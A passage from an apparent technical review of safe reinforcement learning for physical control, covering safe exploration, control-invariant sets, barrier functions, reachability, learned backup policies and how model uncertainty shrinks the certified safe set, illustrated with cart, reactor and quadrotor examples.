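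Prajapat and colleagues let a physically exploring robot travel to a measuring point only if it can reach the point safely and then return safely to a set where it is known to be able to stay. Suppose a robot can roll down a ramp but can't climb it, and it can't yet certify any of the floor below as safe. Under this rule, it has to stay at the top, even if the floor is harmless.

In later work the dynamics are unknown too. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) have the agent choose a plan that satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every model that still fits the data. The agent must always have such a plan, but it seldom has to complete it. After making an informative measurement, it can plan again from its current state without first returning to the safe set.

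Neither method is guaranteed to find every safe behaviour. The 2025 guarantee covers only policies connected, through a continuous path of safe policies, to ones the agent can already certify. Prajapat and colleagues say that an agent cannot discover disconnected safe policies, because finding them would require running policies that might be unsafe.

Suppose, for example, that the polishing machine shakes itself apart at any speed between 5.5 and 6 but runs smoothly above 6. As the agent tests speeds closer to 5.5, the margin shrinks towards zero, and each test certifies a smaller range of new speeds than the one before. Speed 8 is safe, and an operator could turn the dial straight to it, but no series of safe tests at lower speeds will prove that it is safe. The parcel robot, by contrast, could not physically get to the other room because it could not use its doorway.

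### How GoSafe looks for disconnected regions

Baumann and colleagues designed GoSafe to find regions like this. It tests an uncertified policy and watches the machine closely, ready to switch to a certified policy while that can still rescue it. GoSafe has no model of the dynamics. It fits Gaussian processes directly to the reward of each run and to the smallest safety margin during the run. It has three kinds of experiment, and moves on to the next only when the one before has nothing left to offer:

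1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. It varies the starting state as well as the policy, always within what it can certify. This gives it a map of the states from which some known policy keeps the system safe, and those policies become its backups.
3. It tries policies from anywhere in the parameter range, starting from a state on the map. If the system reaches the edge of the map, GoSafe switches to a backup policy.

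When an uncertified policy completes its run without a rescue, GoSafe adds it to the safe set and restarts SafeOpt in the new region. An interrupted policy might also have been safe, so GoSafe tries it again if its map of the states from which backups can rescue the system later grows beyond the point of interruption. Running SafeOpt first matters because, with only a small map, nearly every trial of an uncertified policy would be interrupted. The size of the map therefore also limits which new policies GoSafe can discover.

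Baumann and colleagues prove two guarantees for GoSafe, assuming that it starts with at least one safe policy, that it monitors the state continuously, and that the reward and safety functions are regular in the sense described earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a constraint. With the same probability, GoSafe comes within ε of the best policy in the region it can eventually certify. That best policy is also the best safe policy overall if its path through the state space never touches the edge of the largest map that GoSafe can build without risking a failure.

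For the polishing machine, GoSafe would turn the dial to 8 and return it to 3 if the vibration neared a level that speed 3 could no longer reduce. The trial succeeds if the machine passes through the dangerous speeds too quickly for the vibration to build. If it speeds up slowly, GoSafe interrupts every attempt and speed 8 stays undiscovered.

GoSafe tuned two parameters of a controller that has to balance a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motorized rotating arm. Its first 20 experiments used SafeOpt and found the best controller in the initial safe region. It then used 100 experiments to map starting states before it began trying controllers outside that region. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region containing a controller with a slightly higher reward. The pole never fell during GoSafe's experiments. A rival algorithm,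 which discourages constraint violations but doesn't forbid them, found a similar controller in 28 experiments with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 experiments with 7 failures in another.

The experiment shows that a machine can find a disconnected region without failing. It is weak evidence that finding one is worth the effort, since the gain was small and took well over a hundred extra experiments. The search was also about as easy as such a search can be, with two parameters to tune. The team also had to relax the theory by fixing the width of the confidence ranges in advance and stopping the mapping early.

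### When safety constraints speed up learning

Schiffer and Janson prove that confinement can also help learning. In their problem, the agent incurs a cost of qx² + ru² at each step, with known positive q and r, so it should keep x near zero without using much control. It doesn't know a and b. Regret is the agent's total cost over T steps minus the expected total cost of the best controller in some comparison class, chosen with a and b known. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

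Their 2024 paper proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the growth of regret can be limited to √T if the noise is large enough compared with the distance between the limits, and to T^(2/3) for any subgaussian noise. Noise is subgaussian if its extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's or rarer. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so if constants are also ignored, the average regret per step is 0.001 or 0.01, respectively.

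The faster rate is possible because the safety limits make the agent's data more informative. Suppose it uses the ordinary linear rule u = −0.5x. The expected next position is then (a − 0.5b)x, so the agent can learn only the combination a − 0.5b from the data. The pairs a = 1.2, b = 1 and a = 1.4, b = 1.4 both give 0.7, so the agent cannot distinguish them under this rule, however much data it collects. If the position is 2 and the upper limit is 1, the rule would lead to an expected position of 1.4, so the agent has to push harder, say with u = −1.4. The expected next position is now 1.0 under the first pair and 0.84 under the second, and repeated observations will show which is right. The agent would normally have to add random nudges to its controls to learn this, and those nudges would worsen its performance. Here it learns from corrections it had to make anyway, which Schiffer and Janson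 call "free exploration".

A rough calculation shows where the two rates come from. If the agent explores deliberately for n steps, its estimates of a and b are off by about 1/√n, and each later step adds regret in proportion to that error. The total regret is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is around T^(2/3), so it grows at that rate. If the safety corrections keep improving the estimates, the error at step t is about 1/√t, and the regret from these errors adds up to roughly 2√T. The agent still needs to explore deliberately at first, but √T steps are enough.

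This works only if corrections are frequent, which is why the 2024 result needs large noise. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025), the second part of the series, removes that condition for one comparison class, linear rules cut off at the safety limits. Its algorithm first estimates whether the limits will matter. If they will, the agent learns from the corrections as before. If they won't, the problem is almost the same as the one without constraints, where √T regret was already achievable. The agent then needs a correction with probability about T^(−1/4) at each step, and each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the regret, so the total added over T steps is only about √T. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because that is the lower bound even without constraints.

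These theorems show that safety during learning need not slow it down. They don't show that a small safe set is harmless, because their setting excludes most of the ways it can do harm. The system has only two unknown numbers, a and b, which are the same everywhere, so data from any part of the line improve the predictions for all of it. A single control can also bring the expected position back between the limits from any point, so the agent can return from every region, and there are no disconnected regions for it to miss. Uncertainty about a and b only makes the agent a little too careful near the limits, and this excess caution fades as it learns.

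Schiffer and Janson expect the T^(2/3) result to carry over to more dimensions. It is not known whether the √T result does, partly because a system with several state variables may not be able to return to its safe region in one step. It is also not known whether either rate can be achieved when the comparison is with the best of all safe controllers, even in one dimension. In deep reinforcement learning, adding a safety filter to an ordinary algorithm can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, according to As and colleagues.

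### Training with a known invariant set

An agent can also learn faster if it knows from the start which states are worth practising in. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* on a simulated chemical reactor, where the controller sets the coolant temperature and must keep the reactor's temperature and concentration within limits. They computed the maximal safe set in advance and used it in three ways. Every training episode started inside the set. The agent received 10,000 points for each step that ended inside it and lost 1,000 for each that ended outside. After a step outside, the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state so that the agent could try again.

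For comparison, other agents trained in the same way but with the constraint set in place of the maximal safe set. All the agents then ran without a safety filter from the same 10,000 starting states, and a run counted as a failure if the reactor left the maximal safe set within 200 steps.

| Training episodes | Failure rate, trained with the maximal safe set | Failure rate, trained with the constraint set |
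|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.42% | 34.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.55% | 19.83% |
| 50,000 | 4.84% | 14.58% |

Agents given the maximal safe set performed better after 10,000 episodes than agents without it did after 50,000. Much of the gain probably came from not training on states from which the reactor was bound to fail. The comparison agents also had a harder task, since their reward did not indicate when the reactor had left the maximal safe set but was still within its limits. The test supports telling the agent where the maximal safe set is, but it provides no evidence for using a smaller set. It also assumes an exact model for computing the set, and the agents could leave the set during training, which would be unacceptable in a real reactor.

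In a further test, Bo and colleagues did confine the agent to the safe set. They ran one trained policy, which had a failure rate of 7.91%, in the simulated reactor behind a safety filter. When the filter rejected an action, the agent practised on the model until it found a safe one, or the filter took a safe action from a backup table. The reactor stayed in the safe set for all 10,000 episodes. Afterwards, the policy's failure rate without the filter was 0.02%, so the agent had learned to avoid nearly all of its earlier failures.

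But the agents didn't make full use of the set. In a version with disturbances, which made the safe set smaller, the team also rewarded agents for the reactor's economic performance. The most profitable steady state lay close to the boundary of the set, but the agents settled far from it. Bo and colleagues think the penalty for leaving the set made the boundary look too risky.

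## Enlarging the safe set without changing the model

Bo and colleagues could give their agents the maximal safe set because their reactor's state had only two variables, temperature and concentration. For larger systems, methods usually certify a smaller safe set than the model allows. More computation or a better controller can recover much of the difference without new data about the system.

### How simple shapes and controllers lose safe states

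The cart is on a 20 m track with a wall at each end, and x is its position measured from the middle. It can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² in either direction. When it moves right at speed v, it can avoid the right-hand wall exactly when v² ≤ 10(10 − x). When it moves left at speed v, it can avoid the left-hand wall exactly when v² ≤ 10(10 + x).

A linear controller makes the control a weighted sum of the state variables. One example is u = −0.5x, which pulls the cart towards the middle like a spring and reaches the limit of 5 m/s² exactly at the walls. Under this rule the cart's position and speed travel around an ellipse, so the designer can certify the region

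x²/100 + v²/50 ≤ 1.

This ellipse covers only 59% of the maximal safe set. In the middle of the track it allows 7.1 m/s, while the true limit is 10 m/s. Close to the left wall it allows almost no speed, although a cart heading right from there could safely travel at 14 m/s because it has nearly the whole track to stop in.

This loss comes partly from the controller, which brakes gently in the middle of the track, where a fast cart needs full braking, and partly from the shape. A tilted ellipse with a stronger controller would cover more, but no ellipse can fill the corners of the maximal safe set.

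Polynomial barrier functions allow safe sets with more varied shapes. Engineers often find these functions with sum-of-squares optimization, which searches for polynomials that are sums of squares. Such a polynomial is never negative, so it can serve as proof that a safety condition holds everywhere in a region. The search takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables or the polynomial has a high degree. Yun and colleagues note that, in problems small enough to compute both sets, the resulting set is often much smaller than the maximal safe set.

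Filters that simulate a backup policy do not restrict the safe set to a fixed shape, but they can exclude safe states when the simulation is too short or the policy recovers poorly.

### Certificates made of several pieces

One way to enlarge the safe set is to combine several simple shapes, each with its own controller. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares, 2025) does this for systems whose next state is a linear function of the present state and control, plus noise. The method places several ellipsoids inside the constraint set and arranges them in a cycle. Each ellipsoid's linear controller must move every state in it into the next ellipsoid. The safe set is the convex hull of the ellipsoids, which contains every weighted average of their points.

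The hull is control-invariant because the controller can average the controls for points in the ellipsoids. Suppose the state is 30% of a point p in the first ellipsoid plus 70% of a point q in the second. The controller applies 30% of the control for p plus 70% of the control for q. Since the system is linear, the next state is 30% of p's next state plus 70% of q's. Both of those states lie in ellipsoids, so their average lies in the hull. To compute the control quickly, the method divides the hull into regions and derives a linear rule for each, which gives a piecewise-affine controller.

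Both the cycle and the number of ellipsoids matter. Esmaeili and colleagues found that if each ellipsoid had to be invariant by itself, the search would very likely return the same ellipsoid several times.

Esmaeili and colleagues' main example has two state variables and a six-sided constraint set. No single linear controller could make that whole set invariant at the required contraction rate, but three ellipsoids with three controllers covered nearly all of it. This result applies to the average next state. Noise can still push the system out of the set, so they also design a version that allows for the spread of the noise. They argue that a large safe set is crucial to the agent's performance, but they did not compare an agent's return under sets of different sizes.

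The averaging step fails for nonlinear systems, where the average of two states need not move to the average of their next states. Many methods use a nonlinear term's steepest slope to bound the effect it could have anywhere in the set, and then allow for that much. In a simulation of a robot arm with a flexible joint in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026), this bound was about 17 times as large as the effect that actually occurs at the corners of the set.

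Modares and colleagues' method divides the proposed set into cells and accounts for the curvature of the nonlinear terms within each cell. With the same data and the same proposed shape, 16 cells gave a certified set 5.34 times as wide in every direction as the slope-based one. Because the arm has four state variables, the set's volume was about 800 times as large. Using 64 cells didn't enlarge the set further. They didn't train a reinforcement learning agent inside these sets, so their results concern only set size.

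### Computing the largest set on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does not require choosing a shape for the safe set or a type of controller. It computes the set on a grid, which can represent any shape, and the calculation includes every available action at every grid point.

The drawback of a finer grid is its size, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With n state variables, halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by 2ⁿ, which is 8 for three variables and 1,024 for ten. A quadrotor model with ten variables and 100 points per variable would need 10²⁰ values, which would fill 400 million terabytes at four bytes each.

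Bansal and colleagues describe ways of splitting a system into smaller ones that may share some variables. Splitting a six-variable vehicle model into two groups of three variables reduces the total number of grid points from a trillion to two million. This made exact calculations possible for a six-variable acrobatic quadrotor and for a ten-variable quadrotor model that is valid near hover. Many systems do not split this cleanly, but an engineer can leave a variable out of one group and assume that it always takes its worst value there. The resulting set is still safe, but smaller than the maximal safe set. For linear systems, a formula also gives the value at a single state through an optimization problem, without a grid.

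### Learning the safety value

Reinforcement learning can estimate the same value function from sampled steps, with a neural network in place of the grid. A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For safety, it is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

As before, g(s) is the present margin, and V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have under the safest policy. The Bellman equation for returns adds the present reward to the discounted future value, whereas the safety version takes the smaller of the present and future margins, because a wide margin now can't make up for a crash later.

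Any exact solution V of this equation is safe to use because the states with V(s) ≥ 0, if there are any, form a control-invariant set. Each of these states has g(s) ≥ 0, so it breaks no constraint, and some action leads from it to a state where V is also at least zero.

The equation has many solutions, and some of them certify no state as safe. For example, if the margin never falls below −1, then V = −1 everywhere is such a solution. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the largest solution gives the maximal safe set. Exact calculation starting from V = g converges to this solution. With a neural network, most algorithms are not guaranteed to converge, so He and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours the solution with the largest safe set.

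Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, get a unique solution by adding a discount factor. Without the disturbances that their version also includes, the equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

Each pass now shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so all guesses converge to the same answer. Li and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, their algorithm reaches this answer by alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it, without getting worse at any step.

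That answer equals the true safety value only in the limit as γ approaches 1. For lower γ it can be too high, because the present margin always has some weight. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the margin will be 1 for n steps and −1 after that. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 this is positive for n = 70, so a state 70 steps from a certain crash would be classified as safe. Li and colleagues therefore assume that γ is sufficiently close to 1.

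A neural network adds its own errors. For the cart with a single wall, V = x − v²/10. If the network's estimate of V is half a metre too low, the certified speed at 10 m from the wall falls only slightly, from 10 to 9.7 m/s. If it is half a metre too high, the certified speed rises to 10.2 m/s, at which the cart will hit the wall at 2.2 m/s even with full braking.

The designer could subtract half a metre from every estimate, but this removes the danger only if no error is larger than that, and training does not guarantee such a bound. Even with a bound, the remaining states may not form a control-invariant set, because the estimates could be too low at every state the agent can reach next. Accordingly, He and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for values learned this way. They get one from a different method, which needs a controller already known to be safe and a limit on the learning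 error. Oh and colleagues also tested two filters, and only the one with a learned safety estimate allowed violations.

### Sets defined by a backup policy

A backup policy can define a large safe set without an explicit description of its shape. The designer first certifies a small base set B, such as the states close to a steady hover, together with a base controller that keeps the system in B forever. The backup policy must bring the system to B from further away, then hand over to the base controller.

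Let Φ(s, t) be the state that the system reaches after following the backup policy for t seconds from s. The safe set for a horizon of T seconds is

C_T = { s : Φ(s, t) breaks no constraint for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and Φ(s, T) is in B }.

To test whether a state belongs to C_T, the filter simulates the backup policy from it for T seconds. The proof that C_T is control-invariant has three steps:

1. Start from any state s in C_T and follow the backup policy. The system breaks no constraint on its way to B, and once there it stays for ever, so it never breaks one.
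2. Stop the clock a moment later, at a state s′ on this path. The path from s′ onwards is the remainder of the same path, so it breaks no constraint either. T seconds after s′, the system has had slightly more than T seconds since s, so it is still in B.
3. The state s′ therefore passes the same test as s and belongs to C_T. Since this is true of every state on the path, the backup policy keeps the system in C_T for ever.

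A longer horizon can only enlarge the set. A state that passes the test for T seconds also passes for any longer time, because the system remains in B once it arrives. A better backup policy enlarges the set by bringing the system safely to B from more states within the same time.

For the cart with a single wall, let the base set contain the states in which the cart is at rest, and let the backup policy brake at a constant rate b. The cart recovers within T seconds if v ≤ bT, and it avoids the wall if v² ≤ 2bx. The table shows the highest certified speed at 10 m from the wall.

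| Backup policy | T = 1 s | T = 2 s | T = 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| Brakes at 3.2 m/s² | 3.2 m/s | 6.4 m/s | 8.0 m/s |

With full braking, a two-second horizon is enough to certify the true limit. With the weaker policy, the certified speed stops rising at 8 m/s, because the cart can't stop before the wall from any higher speed. A longer horizon can't make up for a poor backup policy, and it takes more computation because the filter has to check the constraints at more points along the path.

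The backup policy does not need to be proven safe, because if it fails from some state, the simulation shows the failure and the filter excludes that state. As long as the model is exact, a badly trained backup policy therefore shrinks the safe set but does not add unsafe states to it, whereas a badly trained safety value can do either of these.

### Training the backup policy

Engineers usually design backup policies by hand. PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, instead uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to recover from as many states as possible. The certified base set is an ellipsoid around a steady motion, and a linear controller operates inside it.

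In the first phase, an agent learns to reach the base set. It earns β^N if it arrives safely after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and nothing if it breaks a constraint first or never arrives. The value of an action is therefore 1 in the base set, 0 in the failure set, and β times the value at the next step everywhere else. Because β is below 1, this reward favors quick recoveries, which matter because a state counts as safe only if the policy can recover from it within T seconds. With β = 0.92, arriving in 5 steps earns 0.66 and arriving in 20 earns 0.19.

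The second phase freezes this backup policy and trains another policy for the actual task, with the safety filter as its last layer. The team compared the result with a version of PS2-RL that used a hand-designed backup policy. They trained each version ten times per task and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes. Neither version broke a constraint in any episode.

| | Hand-designed backup | Learned backup |
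|---|---|---|
| **Unicycle:** share of states that recover within 1 s | 23% | 33% |
| Sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Heading error | 0.15 rad | 0.11 rad |
| Speed error | 0.43 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| **Quadrotor:** share of states that recover within 2 s | 60% | 84% |
| Position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |
| Velocity error | 1.69 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| Orientation error | 0.78 rad | 0.42 rad |

The errors are root-mean-square differences from a reference path, so large deviations count for more than small ones.

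### The unicycle in its lane

The unicycle is a simple vehicle model whose three state variables are sideways position, speed and heading. It had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane and point within 60° of straight ahead, while following a wavy path that swung 2.5 m to either side. The team tested the backup policies on a grid of nearly five million states. The hand-designed policy was the same linear controller that held the vehicle in the base set.

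No safe agent can follow this path exactly, because the path sometimes leaves the lane. Even a vehicle that matched the path inside the lane and stayed at the edge whenever the path went outside would have a sideways error of about 0.35 m. With the hand-designed backup, the error was therefore about 0.62 m more than the constraint requires, and the learned backup cut this excess to about 0.18 m.

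The speed error nearly doubled, but the reward weighted squared error in sideways position about 19 times as heavily as squared error in speed. With all the weights applied, the average tracking penalty per step fell from roughly 15 to 5.

Other methods did worse on safety or tracking. A barrier function from sum-of-squares optimization kept every episode safe, but its agent had a sideways error of 1.75 m, close to the 1.77 m or so expected from driving straight down the middle of the lane. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the barrier function restricting the agent unnecessarily. An agent that adjusted a penalty on constraint violations during training matched the learned backup's sideways error of 0.52 m, but stayed in the lane for the whole run in only 30% of episodes.

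To test how close a backup policy can come to the maximal safe set, the team trained a new one with three seconds to recover instead of one. On a grid of positions and headings at a speed of 5 m/s, its safe set covered 98.18% of the maximal set from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This is strong evidence that a learned backup can close most of the computational gap in a small system, although the comparison covers only one speed. It doesn't show how the larger set affects the return, because the team did not report training a task policy with it.

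### The quadrotor under its ceiling

The quadrotor's ten state variables describe its position, velocity and orientation. The vertical loop it had to follow included a full flip and rose half a metre above the 3 m ceiling. A grid over all ten variables was infeasible, so the team tested recovery from 3,584 sampled states, most of them close to the path of an unconstrained agent. The hand-designed backup controller was more elaborate this time. It slowed the quadrotor, steered its height towards hover and became more conservative near the ceiling.

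The learned policy improved recovery most in the hardest states. It recovered from 69.3% of the states just below the ceiling, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed policy. Among states under the part of the loop that rises above the ceiling, the rates were 78.6% and 47.3%. The overall rise from 60% to 84% depends on how many states the team drew from each group, so it is not an estimate of how much the whole safe set grew.

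Model predictive shielding, an older method that also simulates a learned recovery policy, kept the quadrotor safe but had a position error of 1.99 m, although it had slightly longer to recover than PS2-RL. Its task policy was trained without the filter, and the filter switched abruptly to the recovery policy whenever it rejected an action.

The agent can also come to depend on the filter. When Yun and colleagues removed it from a trained quadrotor policy, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of about half a metre at its highest point. The policy had learned to propose actions that worked well after the filter corrected them, and many of those actions were unsafe without correction.

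In a further test, the team added a wall on each side of the loop, built a new base set and retrained both policies. The quadrotor again completed every episode safely, with a position error of 0.74 m, but there was no version with a hand-designed backup for comparison.

### What PS2-RL costs and assumes

On a single graphics processor, the backup policy took 14 minutes to train for the unicycle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. The task policies took about 4 and 13 hours, respectively. Once trained, the quadrotor's controller used 0.62 of the 20 milliseconds available for each decision.

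The filter's computation grows far more slowly with the number of state variables than a grid's does. The filter must calculate how a small change in the present state would alter the predicted recovery path, and with the standard method this computation grows with the cube of the number of variables. Going from three variables to ten multiplies it by about 37, while a grid with 100 points per variable grows by a factor of 10¹⁴. More constraints also add computation, though less than in proportion. The two extra walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities the filter had to satisfy, from 110 to 312, but made each decision only 32% slower.

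The guarantee requires exactly known dynamics without random disturbances, and controls that enter the equations of motion linearly. Yun and colleagues suggest that a simulator could replace the equations, but the filter's conditions would then be approximate and need extra margins. They tested PS2-RL only in simulation and name uncertain dynamics and real hardware as future work.

### How far the comparison isolates set size

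The PS2-RL experiments are the most direct evidence that the size of the safe set affects performance. Within each task, the two versions differed only in their backup policy and had the same base set, reward, learning algorithm, training settings and decay rates. The improvement was large and appeared in two quite different systems, without any violations. In the quadrotor task, the safe set grew most near the ceiling, where the agent needed room to follow the loop.

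However, changing the backup policy adds states to the safe set and also changes the filter's limits in states that both versions certify. When the cart is 10 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, a backup that brakes at 5 m/s² would stop it with 7.5 m to spare, and one that brakes at 3.2 m/s² would stop it with 6.1 m to spare. With the same decay rate, the larger margin is allowed to fall faster, so the cart has more freedom in the same state with the stronger backup. Some of the gain in tracking may have come from these looser limits.

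The unicycle's learned backup recovered from 99.08% of the grid states that the hand-designed backup could handle, so the larger set did not fully contain the smaller one. The nesting argument therefore does not strictly guarantee that the learned backup allows at least as high a return as the hand-designed one, although this small loss is unlikely to have mattered here.

The choice of tasks probably made the effect larger than usual. Yun and colleagues designed both reference paths to leave the constraint set, so the best safe behaviour ran along its edge, as on the cart's trip to the wall. They did not test a task like the cart's trip to the mark, where a larger safe set brings almost no gain.

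Each task also had only two safe sets to compare, too few to show whether the gains level off as the set grows. A cleaner experiment would keep one backup policy and train agents with several horizons, since the resulting sets are certain to nest. It would also use a filter with no decay rate, so the agents differed only in which states they were allowed to enter.

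## How model error shrinks the safe set

PS2-RL relies on an exact model. With an uncertain model, a state no longer belongs to the safe set if even one behaviour within the error bound would make failure unavoidable.

### A push the model leaves out

Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it by a = 5 m/s², but a slope in the floor, missing from the model, may push the cart towards the wall with an acceleration of up to d. At worst the cart slows by only a − d, so the designer can certify a braking rate of

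b = a − d,

and the safe set is v² ≤ 2(a − d)x. Its area is √(1 − d/a) times the area of the maximal safe set for a level floor. The table shows what the uncertainty costs on the 20 m trip to the wall if the floor turns out to be level after all.

| Largest unmodelled push d | Certified braking b | Share of the maximal set's area | Time to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m/s² | 100% | 4.0 s |
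| 1.8 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² | 80% | 4.5 s |
| 3.75 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² | 50% | 6.3 s |
| 4.8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 20% | 14.4 s |

The last step, from 3.75 to 4.8 m/s², adds about eight seconds. Once d exceeds 5, the brakes can't hold even a stationary cart against the push, so the safe set is empty.

At the boundary, the filter has to make the cart brake as hard as it can, rather than gently at rate b, because the push could come at any moment. When no push comes, the cart slows more than it needed to and ends up inside the boundary. It can then speed up again, so it follows the boundary in small jerks.

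Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) prove in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that the error bound matters most at the edge of the set. A system that moves continuously can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. If a controller can prevent that crossing under every error in the range, the set stays control-invariant however wrong the model is in the interior. The cart's designer therefore needs a good bound for a fast cart close to its speed limit, but can tolerate a poor one for a slow cart far from the wall.

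Fisac and colleagues also flew a quadrotor under a deliberately cautious bound. They assumed that its vertical acceleration could differ from the model's prediction by up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, anywhere in the room. A learning controller had to alternate quickly between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m, starting in mid-air with all its weights at zero. The quadrotor dropped at once, and the safety controller stopped its fall with full thrust just above the floor. The safety controller kept taking over for a while, which slowed learning because data from those moments reveal little about how the learning controller flies. After about a minute, the quadrotor roughly followed its target, and the safety controller intervened only during the fast descents, when a collision was still possible under the bound. The quadrotor never crashed. Without a comparable flight under a tighter bound, we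 can't tell how much the cautious bound reduced tracking accuracy.

The computational loss adds to this. According to *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), barrier functions that allow for disturbances usually certify only part of the largest set that is safe under the uncertain model.

### When no safe set is left

For linear systems, engineers can calculate how a growing disturbance eats into the safe set. Let the next state be Ax + Bu + w, where u is the control and w a disturbance of limited size. The standard calculation, which Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, take as their starting point, begins with the constraint set and repeats four operations:

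1. Shrink the current set by the range of w, so that no disturbance can carry the system out.
2. Enlarge the result by the distance the control can correct.
3. Find all the states that A carries into this enlarged set.
4. Keep only those that are also in the constraint set.

If the set converges to a non-empty limit, that limit is the largest set in which a controller can keep the system. If the set becomes empty, no controller can keep the system within its constraints forever.

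Suppose a single number x must stay between −10 and 10. On its own, x grows by 20% per step, so the next state is 1.2x + u + w, where the control u can be anything from −3 to 3 and w anything from −d to d. The safe set always runs from −c to c, and each pass replaces c with the smaller of 10 and (c − d + 3)/1.2.

For d up to 1, c stays at 10, so the uncertainty does not shrink the safe set. For d between 1 and 2.5, c settles at 5(3 − d), which is 5 for d = 2 and 2.5 for d = 2.5. The set therefore shrinks gradually to a quarter of its original range, but for any larger d it vanishes entirely. With d = 2.6, for example, c falls below 2.6 after 15 passes. The set is then narrower than the range of the disturbance, and the next pass empties it.

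Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for identifying disturbances too large for any controller to handle, without running the full calculation. If deviations grow by themselves, as in this example, the critical disturbance size depends mainly on how fast they grow. The shape of the constraints matters more if deviations die out by themselves.

### How small errors grow along a prediction

Many filters predict several steps ahead, and each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose the model's error in a single step is at most e. After one step the predicted state is off by up to e. The second prediction starts from this slightly wrong state, so the old error may grow before the model adds a new one. The Lipschitz constant L limits this growth: two states that are a small distance apart are at most L times that distance apart one step later. The error after k + 1 steps is therefore at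 most L times the error after k steps, plus e. Adding this up over H steps gives

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

With e = 0.01, L = 1.2 and H = 10, the limit is about 0.26, or 26 times the one-step error. After 20 steps it is 1.87. If L is 1, the errors add up to 0.1 after ten steps, and if L is 0.8, their total never exceeds 0.05.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this bound for a fixed sequence of actions. The bound also covers random systems if error is the distance between the predicted and true probability distributions. L can be the Lipschitz constant of either the model or the true system, whichever is smaller. For deterministic linear systems, the error can reach the bound. Planning may add to the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent that plans more inside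 a flawed model may exploit the model's errors more, choosing plans that look good only because the predictions are wrong.

To remain safe, a planner has to keep each predicted state at least as far from the limits as the possible error at that step. If the true state must stay between −1 and 1, the numbers above leave the predicted state a range of ±0.74 after ten steps and ±0.13 after sixteen. After seventeen steps the possible error is 1.06, more than the distance from the middle to either limit, so the planner has no solution. Looking further ahead could only enlarge a backup policy's safe set if the model were exact, but with an uncertain model each extra step also narrows the range allowed for the predicted state.

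Feedback can slow the growth of the error. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, plan a path of states z and controls v, and then apply

u = v + K(x − z),

which corrects the control whenever the measured state x strays from the plan. In the one-variable example, K = −0.7 turns the growth factor of 1.2 into 0.5. The error then never exceeds 0.02, and the planner has to hold back only 0.014 of its control for corrections. The range of states around the planned path that the system may reach is the tube.

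### Error bounds learned from data

A fixed bound has to cover the worst error anywhere, so it is too cautious wherever the model is good. Fisac and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian process. They measure the difference between the quadrotor's actual acceleration and the model's prediction in the states it visits. From these measurements, the Gaussian process estimates the model's error in every state, with a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The bound is then

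m(x) − zσ(x) ≤ error ≤ m(x) + zσ(x),

where z = 1.96 gives 95% confidence for a single quantity. The mean corrects the model, so the controller needs to guard only against the width of the range. The range is narrow near the data and wide far from them.

Suppose many slow stops have narrowed the estimate of the cart's braking rate to 5 ± 0.4 m/s² at speeds below 5 m/s, but the uncertainty above that speed is still ±2 m/s². The designer can certify braking at 4.6 m/s² below 5 m/s and 3 m/s² above it, which gives a maximum safe speed of 8.3 m/s at 10 m from the wall. Using the wider range at all speeds would lower that maximum to 7.7 m/s.

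A large z can undo this gain. Fisac and colleagues note that a confidence level close to 1 can leave a small or even empty safe set. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2022) describes a similar difficulty in tuning the settings of a planning controller. A new setting must satisfy a condition of the form "mean plus a multiple of σ is at most zero", and when data are scarce there may be no such setting. The algorithm then lowers the required probability of safety until it finds one, which weakens the guarantee. Kushwaha and Biron list a related open problem for methods that pair a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, which certifies stability. When the model is uncertain, there may be no action that meets both conditions.

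### Ignorance and randomness

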